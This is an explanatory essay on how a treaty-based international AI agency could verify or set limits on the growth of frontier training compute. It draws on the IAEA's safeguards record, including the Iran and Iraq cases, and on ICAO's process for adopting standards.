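# Inspection-Only and Rule-Setting Mandates for an International AI Agency

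## A yearly limit on AI training compute and the agency proposed to run it

An international AI agency is a body that governments would create by treaty to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. No such agency exists. Proposals for one usually borrow from two older organisations: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies nuclear obligations that states accepted in a separate treaty, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which adopts technical standards for air travel. Borrowing from both obscures the choice between an agency that inspects and one that sets rules. An inspector checks whether states keep the limits they have set themselves, while a rule-setter can change those limits. This section illustrates the difference with a limit on how fast the computing power used to train frontier models may grow each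 year.

### Training compute

Developers train an AI model by running arithmetic operations over data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of these operations, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten thousand A100s about a year of continuous operation. Newer chips are faster, but training compute is still calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the time they run.

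Compute attracts regulators largely because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to control. Anyone can easily copy a dataset or a training method, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) builds its case on this difference. A large run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders have a chance of detecting it. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and auditors can count operations. A small number of firms dominate several steps in making the chips, so governments have few companies to monitor. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, and that cutting compute to stay under a limit generally produces a weaker model, which is the limit's purpose.

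They also acknowledge that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and they argue that it should generally not determine on its own which safety measures apply. Existing law has mostly used compute this way. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and attaches duties such as evaluation and incident reporting. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government about models above 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit on growth relies more heavily on compute as a measure, because it would prohibit training above a threshold instead of only triggering duties.

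### The allowance and the fixed ceiling

A compute growth allowance is a limit on how much the largest permitted training compute may rise from one year to the next. As a formula:

A(t) = A₀ × gᵗ

Here A₀ is the limit in the starting year, g is the factor by which the limit grows each year, and t is the number of years since the start. If A₀ is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and g is 2, the limit after three years is 5 × 10²⁶ × 2³ = 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

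How strict a factor of 2 is depends on how fast training compute would grow without it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year. The growth came from running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better processors. From the same starting point, three years of fivefold growth would lead to 6.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly sixteen times the allowance. An allowance with g at 4.5 might restrain nobody, since the true trend could be below 4.5.

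A fixed ceiling is the special case where g equals 1. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, works through an example with a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Starting from 5 × 10²⁶, developers on Epoch AI's trend would reach that ceiling after one doubling, in a little over five months, and could not scale up further until someone raised it. Under the allowance above, they could train at 10²⁷ after one year, at 2 × 10²⁷ after two, and so on without end. Because the allowance only delays each increase, people who think some scale of training is too dangerous will find it too weak, whatever g is.

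The formula's starting value is less certain than it looks, because laboratories mostly keep their training compute secret and public figures are outsiders' estimates. The largest run that Epoch AI lists alongside its interval is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated his company's use. Most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which produce more capability from the same compute. A developer whose training compute is now 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fivefold a year would not reach the limit in the example for about 21 months.

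### Where the proposal came from

In February 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the leading AI projects might at some point need to agree to cap "the rate of growth of compute" used for new models. The agreement would be among developers, not states. The suggestion takes up one sentence of a document mostly about how the company meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI proposed no figure, yearly schedule or agency, although it did want major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

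Three months later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever discussed two ways to coordinate the leading efforts to build systems far more capable than AGI. Governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many of those efforts, or the parties could agree to limit the yearly growth rate of frontier AI capability, rather than of compute, with a new organisation backing the agreement. This organisation would be "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. It would have authority over any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and it could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and place restrictions on deployment and security. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make the scheme workable.

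The February text limits compute but doesn't propose an agency, while the May text proposes an agency but limits capability rather than compute. Having an international agency run a compute growth allowance would combine the two proposals, though neither spells this out. The combination is sensible because inspectors can count operations, and there is no agreed unit of capability.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the proposal for an agency, and others suggested ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as alternative models. By March 2024 Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, judged that the search for a single institution had faded and expected a patchwork of overlapping bodies. Scholars still returned to the nuclear case. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*,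 reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it, several of which treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material. Citing Sastry and colleagues, Hatz notes that the comparison is weak in places, because chips emit no radiation for a detector to pick up and controlling hardware no longer contains a trained model once someone releases its parameters.

Pace got less attention than institutions, but Sastry and colleagues did discuss it, noting that if one company slows down alone, its rivals may carry on. Rules binding everyone would solve that, though they saw reason to doubt that such rules could span rival blocs. They also sketched a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips and release them to the market at a chosen speed. For example, the reserve could review the evidence every six months and fill only half of each order if progress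 looked too fast. They were openly uneasy about giving anyone that much discretion over a whole technical field, and called it a power that society "rarely entrusts to policymakers".

In 2026 people at leading AI laboratories revived the idea of slowing AI development. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* in June that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when needed, but they did not name a compute limit. In July Altman called for a US-led forum that "establishes accepted standards", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

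The newest proposal replaces compute limits with limits on other measurements. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and hold at each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss accounts for gains from better pretraining methods as well as from bigger runs, but it is much harder to enforce. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model trained never to produce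 the letter Z would score infinitely badly on the usual measure and could still be extremely capable. Catching subtler tricks would take auditors who read the training code and the datasets. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a larger regime. But an international inspectorate would have to do this auditing inside the laboratories of rival powers, so counting operations looks less demanding.

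### How a treaty binds a state

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and consent comes in stages. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the standard rules. Signature usually signals an intention to join; until it ratifies, a signatory's main duty is to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state commits itself by ratifying. Its government first obtains whatever approval its own law requires (for a treaty under the US Constitution, the votes of two thirds of the senators present) and then deposits a formal instrument. Once the treaty is in force for that state, the state must carry it out in good faith. A government that has promised to keep training runs under a limit normally needs domestic law to make the companies developing AI comply.

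A growth limit is hard to tighten by amendment because, unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Suppose forty states ratify an allowance with g at 2 and later negotiate a cut to 1.5. Thirty-nine ratify the cut, but the fortieth, home to a leading developer, does not and remains bound only by the old limit. Three years later, its developers may train with 8 times the compute permitted when the cut took effect, while developers in the other states may use about 3.4 times. Because the thirty-nine can foresee this gap, they also have strong reason not to ratify the cut.

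Delay in agreeing on a limit would also do damage. Klein and Patrick call negotiating and ratifying conventions painstaking, and expect it to be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. If Epoch AI's trend continued, frontier training compute would grow 25-fold during two years spent ratifying a first limit.

States can also leave a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and North Korea invoked that clause in 2003. A right to withdraw makes a treaty's demands less binding, since a government that dislikes a new obligation can leave the treaty entirely, but it weakens the treaty's protection just as much.

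### Three powers and two mandates

Suppose the limit is 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and inspectors find a training run that used 6 × 10²⁷. A treaty can give different bodies the powers to set the limit, check compliance, and decide whether and how to penalize the state responsible. Sastry and colleagues observe, for example, that regulators could reduce the flow of chips to an actor as a penalty for past violations. Governments that control chip exports could do this based on an agency's report, so the agency itself would not need the power to punish anyone.

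The names of existing bodies are a poor guide to their powers, so a negotiator learns very little about what to put in a treaty from the phrase "an IAEA for AI." Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and distinguished institutions that coordinate policy and regulation from those that enforce standards or restrictions. The IAEA is among the common examples of both.

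The two mandates differ in whether the agency can change a state's obligations without that state's fresh consent. Fresh consent means that the state accepts the particular change when it is made, by ratifying it or by some equally express act. An inspection-only mandate lets the agency verify and report on obligations that states have set by treaty, but not change them. A rule-setting mandate lets the agency adopt or change obligations without each state ratifying the change. Rule-setting still rests on consent, but the consent is earlier and more general, because a state that ratifies the original treaty delegates to the agency the authority to decide later on its behalf. Silence does not count as fresh consent, so a body like ICAO, whose members can decline a new standard by giving notice, has a rule-setting mandate, though it binds its members much less tightly.

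If the treaty fixes both A₀ and g, the agency is inspection-only even though the limit rises every year, because each year's figure follows from numbers that every party ratified. An agency that studies the evidence and recommends a lower g is also inspection-only, as long as the old g applies to each state until that state accepts the new one. If the agency's council can reset g by its own decision, the mandate is rule-setting, even if the council never uses the power. Whether the agency can impose sanctions does not affect which kind of mandate it has.

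OpenAI's May 2023 proposal has elements of both mandates. The parties would agree on the yearly rate with the new organisation's backing, which is compatible with an inspection-only mandate. But the organisation would also "place restrictions on degrees of deployment", and if it could choose those restrictions itself, it would be setting rules.

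## How the IAEA verifies rules it did not make

The IAEA is the usual example of an inspection-only agency. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the IAEA checks that they are not diverting civilian nuclear material into bombs. Governments made that promise to one another, and the Agency cannot change it. The legal documents mostly support the inspection-only label. In a few cases, though, choosing how to check has come close to setting states' obligations, and Iran and Russia have objected in those cases.

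### Three acts of consent

The IAEA Statute, which entered into force in 1957, gives the Agency no general right to inspect its members, so a country can join without being inspected. The Agency may apply safeguards (accounting, monitoring and inspection to detect diversion) to projects it has helped to supply. It may apply them to other activities only when a state or group of states asks it to.

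Article III of the NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and to conclude its own agreement with the Agency for this purpose. These agreements follow a model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. An agreement takes effect when the state confirms that it has met its own constitutional requirements, and it lasts as long as the state stays in the NPT.

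A state has by then consented three times, to the Statute, the NPT and its own safeguards agreement. Changing the safeguards agreement requires the consent of both the state and the Agency. An amendment to the Statute, however, binds every member, including those that did not accept it, once two thirds of the General Conference have voted for it and two thirds of the members have accepted it. A member that objects may leave. The members hold this power collectively, and they cannot use it to change what states owe under the NPT. Amending the Statute can also be slow. An amendment to enlarge the Agency's governing board, which the General Conference approved in 1999, still lacked enough acceptances a quarter of a century later.

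### Declaring, counting and inspecting

Safeguards start with the state's own declaration. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, the state sends the Agency a report on all its nuclear material. It divides its facilities into "material balance areas", zones small enough for someone to measure everything that enters and leaves, and then reports each month's changes. From time to time the plant operator counts what is physically there and compares the count with the books:

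MUF = (B + I − D) − E

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the physical stock at the start of a period, plus increases and minus decreases, less the physical stock at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg, its books should show 530 kg. If the operator finds only 527 kg, the MUF is 3 kg. Whether that matters depends on how accurately the plant can measure, so the Agency has to state the limits of accuracy along with the figure. If the uncertainty is 4 kg, there may be nothing missing.

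Inspectors check the declaration by examining records, taking their own measurements and samples, and using seals and cameras between visits. In INFCIRC/153, governments agreed on close limits to these inspections as well as on what inspectors would look for. On routine visits, inspectors may only see the records and go to agreed "strategic points". They usually give between a day and a week of notice, although some routine inspections may be unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors. A formula also limits the amount of inspection. At a plant handling plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger, but the maximum is never set below 450 inspector-days. A plant with 400 kg can therefore receive up to 600 inspector-days a year.

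If the information a state provides is inadequate, the Agency can ask for a special inspection, which may cover places that routine inspections do not. It must first consult the state and obtain its agreement to the access. If the state refuses, the Agency's governing board can declare the matter essential and urgent and call on the state to comply, but it cannot force the state to grant access. North Korea refused such a request in 1993 and gave notice that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal.

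### From a finding to the Security Council

Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 governments that decides most questions by simple majority. The Board can find a state in non-compliance, or it can find that the Agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted. The second finding is easier to support because it does not require proof that the state diverted anything.

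Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Board then calls on the state to correct the breach and "shall report" the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Agency's own penalties are slight. The Board can cut off assistance and ask for supplied materials back, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges. Heavier penalties are up to the Security Council or individual governments. The Vienna think tank VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of non-compliance in the Agency's history up to that year.

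The duty to report has no deadline, and in the latest Iranian case the Board took nearly 15 months. It found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, mainly over uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, called reporting mandatory but said the Board had put it off at five successive meetings to give Iran time. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, noted that the Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China are allies of Iran and hold vetoes. An inspector's finding therefore has serious consequences for a state only if both the Board and the Security Council act on it.

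### What Iraq had hidden

Iraq was an NPT party with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and through the 1980s inspectors checked its declared material and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors working under a Security Council mandate uncovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at a site that Agency inspectors had visited regularly. INFCIRC/153 covered all of Iraq's nuclear material in principle, but under its routine procedures inspectors learned very little about anything a state had not declared.

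In responding, the Agency's staff had to sort their ideas by whether existing agreements allowed them. The Agency went ahead with measures that needed no new consent, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors could already enter. The rest went into a separate instrument, the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it declares much more, including uranium mines, factories for centrifuge parts and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may then visit a wider range of places at short notice to check for undeclared work. The IAEA has described the purpose as credible assurance about "the absence of undeclared material and activities" as well as about declared material.

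Each state may refuse the Protocol, and Brazil has long done so. Iran signed it in 2003 but never brought it into force, applied it provisionally until 2006 and again under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped in February 2021. Even after the plain failure in Iraq, the Agency could not extend its access on its own authority, and the Protocol took six years to produce. If the compute used to train frontier AI keeps growing fivefold a year, it will increase more than 15,000-fold in six years.

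The Agency has no greater power over nuclear safety, even though it writes standards there. Under the Statute, these apply to its own operations, to projects it assists and wherever a state asks for them. A government that builds a reactor without the Agency's help is not bound by them unless it accepts them in some other way. In practice they still matter. Yonhap's *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026) reported Rafael Grossi, the Director General, as saying that without the Agency's reviews and safety checks "there is no confidence" in a nuclear plant. This gives the Agency influence over governments that want to reassure their neighbours, but it would have much less over a government that did not.

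### Where checking comes close to rule-making

The Statute gives the Board one power that looks like rule-setting, which is to add new substances to the definition of nuclear material. Under INFCIRC/153, however, an addition made after a state's agreement takes effect applies to that state "only upon acceptance by the State", so a majority of governments cannot impose inspection of a new element on states that already have agreements. When the Board became concerned about neptunium in the 1990s, it settled for voluntary arrangements. The Board has more freedom to loosen the rules, which worried the agreements' drafters less. States may ask the Agency to exempt small amounts of material, such as one kilogram of plutonium, and the Board can raise these amounts for everyone by its own decision.

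The Agency also sets numbers that the agreements leave out. Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards aim to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" in good time, but the document gives no figure. On expert advice, the Agency set the significant quantity at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount needed to make a first bomb. For example, the Agency estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg in June 2025, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need much less than one significant quantity to make a bomb. Measurement error can also exceed these amounts. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, which is one reason the Agency also relies on seals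 and cameras.

Setting this number does not make the Agency a rule-setter, because the amount a state may divert to a weapon is zero. A state that diverts one kilogram has broken its promise even if no inspector was looking for so little. A compute limit, by contrast, would be a large positive number, and developers would have strong reason to train right up to it. An AI agency that set its own technical tolerance, as the IAEA does, would therefore change what developers could do. If the limit were 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the agency chose to report only runs at least 10% over it, the working limit would be 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

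Iran and the Agency disagree over "modified Code 3.1", which governs when a state must reveal a new nuclear plant. INFCIRC/153 requires design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and leaves the exact timing to the Subsidiary Arrangements, a technical annex agreed between the Agency and the state. The annex's original Code 3.1 normally allowed a state to wait until 180 days before the material arrived. In 1992, with Iraq in mind, the Board asked states to accept a modified version, under which they report a plant as soon as they decide to build it. Iran accepted by letter in 2003, but returned to the original version in 2007, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the new one. It applied the modified version again under the 2015 deal and stopped on 23 February 2021.

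The Agency replies that Iran agreed to the modified code and cannot withdraw from it alone, because changing the arrangement requires both sides. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (IAEA, 2026), Grossi's June report to the Board, calls the code a legal obligation and describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that does not apply it. The Agency has the better case on the text, since INFCIRC/153 lets the two sides change the annex without amending the agreement. Still, Iran had a point about how much had changed, because an official's letter had turned a duty to give six months' notice into a duty to give several years'. In 2009 the Agency's own legal adviser said that Iran was acting inconsistently with the annex, but that it was hard to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because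 the Agency had treated the older timing as sufficient for so long. The dispute has practical consequences. In June 2026 the Agency did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, and by November Iran had still not let inspectors in or shown them the design, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

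For decades, IAEA inspectors applied much the same checklist to the same type of plant in every country. In the 2000s the Agency adopted what it called the state-level concept and began planning its work around each state as a whole, considering everything it knew about the state's nuclear industry, including satellite images and information from other governments. From 2012 Russia led the opposition to the concept, objecting to the Agency's discretion. Russian diplomats argued that member states had never approved the change, that staff judgement was replacing common criteria and might lead to unequal treatment, and that other governments could feed the Agency false intelligence. The Agency and its Western supporters replied that the concept used only existing powers. INFCIRC/153 does list the nature of a state's fuel cycle and its nuclear links with other states among the criteria for planning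 routine inspections. In 2014 the Director General assured members that the concept created no new rights or obligations, and the Agency kept it.

That assurance was right about obligations. Because obligations are what separate the two mandates, the IAEA remained an inspection-only body. But a decision by international officials can now leave two states with identical duties facing quite different burdens. A government that ratifies an inspection-only treaty for AI may be surprised by how much of this discretion the treaty gives officials. Negotiators who want to limit that discretion have to write the limits into the treaty, as INFCIRC/153 does with its formula for inspector-days.

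### A schedule of numbers in the 2015 Iran deal

The nearest nuclear parallel to a compute growth allowance is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted numerical limits on its nuclear programme, and the others lifted sanctions. The limits ran for different periods.

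| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg, measured as uranium hexafluoride gas | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | None | 15 years |

After eight years, Iran could start building advanced centrifuges in limited numbers, at first without their rotors. US officials said the limits together would keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb.

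The IAEA chose none of these figures. Its Board authorised it to verify them, and Grossi has described the same procedure for any new agreement. The parties agree on terms and ask the Agency to verify them, and he then asks his Board for permission. The deal itself set the dates on which limits would relax, so the Agency could check changing obligations for years without deciding any of them. An agency could verify an allowance with a fixed growth factor in the same way.

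Even a text this detailed left questions about what to count. The stock limit was in kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which is about 68% uranium by weight, so the 300 kg limit meant 202.8 kg of uranium in any other form. Some enriched uranium was stuck in pipework, where Iran could not readily recover it. The parties decided through their own Joint Commission whether such residues counted, and the Agency applied their decisions. An inspection-only agency needs a similar body to settle such questions, or its inspectors will end up settling them.

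The Agency was able to verify the deal's limits. For more than two years it found Iran within the main ones, except on two occasions in 2016 when Iran's stock of heavy water slightly exceeded the 130-tonne cap. The first Trump administration nevertheless withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. It argued that the deal gave Iran too much and provided too little inspection, which the deal's supporters disputed (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). In July 2019 the Agency verified that Iran had passed the 300 kg limit, and a week later that it was enriching above 3.67%. Iran reached 60% in 2021, a short step from the roughly 90% that weapons require. By 13 June 2025 it held an estimated 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, nearly 49 times the limit. Inspectors had reported the breaches promptly, but their reports did not bring back a party that no longer wanted the deal.

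In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany restored older UN sanctions through a procedure in the Security Council resolution that had endorsed the Iran nuclear deal. Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* explains that this also restored a ban on uranium enrichment. Neither the NPT nor Iran's safeguards agreement forbids enrichment, and Iran had not consented to the ban. To the extent that the nuclear system has a rule-setter, it is the Security Council, which acts against one country at a time while the IAEA checks whether that country obeys.

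### Inspections in Iran since the bombing

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined nine days later. The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for the inspectors' return, which Iran declared void in November after another critical Board resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026) reported that Grossi said inspections would follow, while Iran denied having agreed to any at the bombed enrichment sites.

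Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that they had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Nobody outside Iran can say how much of the 440.9 kg survived, although the Agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site.

Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow, but will not discuss inspections while the US president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran has also demanded that the Agency keep information about its programme confidential. The Agency replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. This is a strong legal position, because INFCIRC/153 contains no exception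 for war. But Iran's complaint is harder to dismiss politically, since two governments that judge its compliance, or support those who do, have bombed plants that were under inspection. A government asked to give inspectors a list of its largest data centres might well consider which other governments could see it.

### The states with no duty to accept inspection

The duty in Article III to accept safeguards falls only on states without nuclear weapons, so the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) are exempt. In *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation traces the American safeguards agreement to negotiations in 1967, when Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to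 a clause that covered only countries like themselves. The United States responded by offering to open civilian plants to the Agency, and the resulting agreement took effect in 1980. The other four later made voluntary offers. Each state chooses which facilities to list, the Agency inspects only a few of them, and military programmes are excluded.

An AI agency would have to start with the countries that the IAEA inspects least. The leading developers are in the United States and China, so a compute limit would bind there first and might not affect most other countries for years. For half a century, the IAEA has mainly checked states that had given up a weapon the great powers kept, and it has almost no record of holding a great power to a limit. Judging and enforcing compliance would also be awkward. The IAEA Statute reserves Board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology.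 If an AI agency were built the same way, the United States and China would help judge their own compliance, and each could veto any action that reached the Security Council.

Arms control offers a more equal model. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same duties on every party, and its inspectors oversaw the destruction of the stockpiles that the United States and Russia had declared. So great powers can accept inspection when their rivals accept it too. Penalizing violations has been harder. Wasil writes that Russia shielded Syria in the Security Council after the convention's members suspended some of Syria's privileges, and that no official international investigation followed when the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

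### Whether AI is too unlike uranium

In the best-known case against the nuclear model, *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023), arms control researchers Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argue that governments built the IAEA in response to a danger made obvious by Hiroshima, whereas existential risk from AI was still hypothetical and was distracting attention from existing harms. They also argue that nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce and leave traces that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts, while AI is mostly software, has countless ordinary uses, and cannot be recalled after an open-source release. They conclude that IAEA-style verification "would therefore not work for AI".

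Wasil, who is more sympathetic to the model, partly concedes the argument about danger. He agrees that the IAEA depended on a shared view of the threat, and that experts still disagree about when and how advanced AI might become dangerous. But he points out that governments at the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic harm". He argues that if governments came to agree on limits, they would need a trusted way to check on one another. His argument holds whether or not Afina and Lewis are right about the risk, because an inspectorate is useful only once states have decided to limit something.

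The technical argument is strong against a treaty that would require inspectors to track every copy of a trained model, which no inspector could do. It is much weaker against a compute allowance, which limits only the largest new training runs, because the hardware for those is harder to hide. Afina and Lewis acknowledge the heavy investment and supercomputers involved, but they quickly move on to how widely people use the results. Wasil mentions proposals to monitor advanced chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium, and these rely on the investment and hardware that Afina and Lewis pass over. Chips are a poorer target for monitoring than plutonium, though, since a data centre running a forbidden training job may look from outside like one serving customers.

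Afina and Lewis do favour an international institution, either an expert panel like the one on climate change or an expanded role for the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency whose radio regulations governments revise at regular conferences. They value that regular revision because AI moves fast, and this is where the comparison with uranium most weakens the case for an inspection-only agency. The IAEA has been able to keep its 8 kg figure for plutonium since the 1970s because the physics of a bomb has not changed. But AI training methods keep improving, so inspectors could verify a compute limit perfectly and still find, a few years later, that developers were building far more dangerous systems within it.

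## How ICAO adopts standards that states can decline

ICAO, a UN agency with 193 member states, can change its rules without every member ratifying the change, which the IAEA cannot do. Members may decline new standards but mostly comply, largely because of how air travel works, and their reasons may not apply to AI. ICAO also runs a scheme that charges airlines for emissions above a baseline, which is the closest precedent for a compute growth allowance.

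### Adopting a standard

ICAO works under the Chicago Convention, signed in December 1944 and published in the UN's treaty series as the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948). Article 37 lists eleven subjects on which ICAO is to adopt standards, from airport markings to pilots' licences, and adds any other matter concerned with the "safety, regularity, and efficiency of air navigation". ICAO now has standards for aircraft noise and carbon dioxide, although the list includes neither. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let an agency regulate things nobody had thought of when states ratified it. That would be useful in a fast-moving field, but a cautious government might refuse to sign because of it.

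The full ICAO Assembly elects 36 states to the Council every three years. Under Articles 54(l) and 90, the Council adopts standards as annexes to the Convention by a two-thirds vote, now 24 votes, and sends them to every member. An annex or amendment takes effect within three months, or on a later date the Council sets, unless a majority of members (97 of 193) register their disapproval first. According to SKYbrary's *ICAO Amendment Process*, an entry in an aviation safety encyclopedia, a majority has never done so. The International Maritime Organization also treats silence as acceptance, but sets its own thresholds.

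Amending the Convention is much harder than adopting a standard. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and then ratification by at least two thirds of the members, currently 129 states, and it binds only the states that ratify it. A new annex standard applies even to states that had no vote on it. Russia lost its Council seat in 2022 and failed to regain it in 2025 (ATAG, *ICAO Assembly/42*, 2025), but the Council's new standards still apply to it unless it gives notice that it is declining them.

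ICAO's process is slow even though its standards do not need ratification. ICAO says a standard usually takes about two years to go from first proposal to adoption, and according to SKYbrary it starts to apply about eight months later. An AI agency that only had to change one number could presumably move faster than ICAO does when it drafts runway specifications, but it would still have to consult the governments concerned.

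ICAO's 19 annexes now contain more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. In 1947, ICAO's Assembly defined a standard as a specification whose uniform application is necessary for safety or regularity, and to which states will conform. Uniform application of a recommended practice is only desirable, and states will try to conform to it. Drafters use "shall" in standards and "should" in recommended practices.

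### How far a standard binds

Under Article 38, a state that finds it "impracticable to comply" with a standard, or considers different rules necessary, may depart from the standard but must immediately notify ICAO of the difference between its own practice and the standard. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules has sixty days from the amendment's adoption to give notice. ICAO then informs the other members. Nobody has to approve the difference, and the state does not have to prove that compliance is impracticable.

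A standard therefore binds a state unless the state notifies ICAO of a difference, which releases it from complying on that point. A state that neither complies nor gives notice breaches the Convention, because it cannot opt out of the duty to notify. Recommended practices create no duty to notify.

Governments have described this arrangement in opposite ways. Panama signed the Convention in 1944 on the understanding that the annexes "constitute recommendations only". An EU text reproduced by EU Monitor calls standards binding on all members once they are in effect. Panama understated the duty, since a state would not have to report that it was ignoring a recommendation. The EU's wording is closer, but the EU also departs from some standards. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025) covers a standing procedure for agreeing what position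 to take on new standards and which differences to notify. The United States publishes a long list of its own differences.

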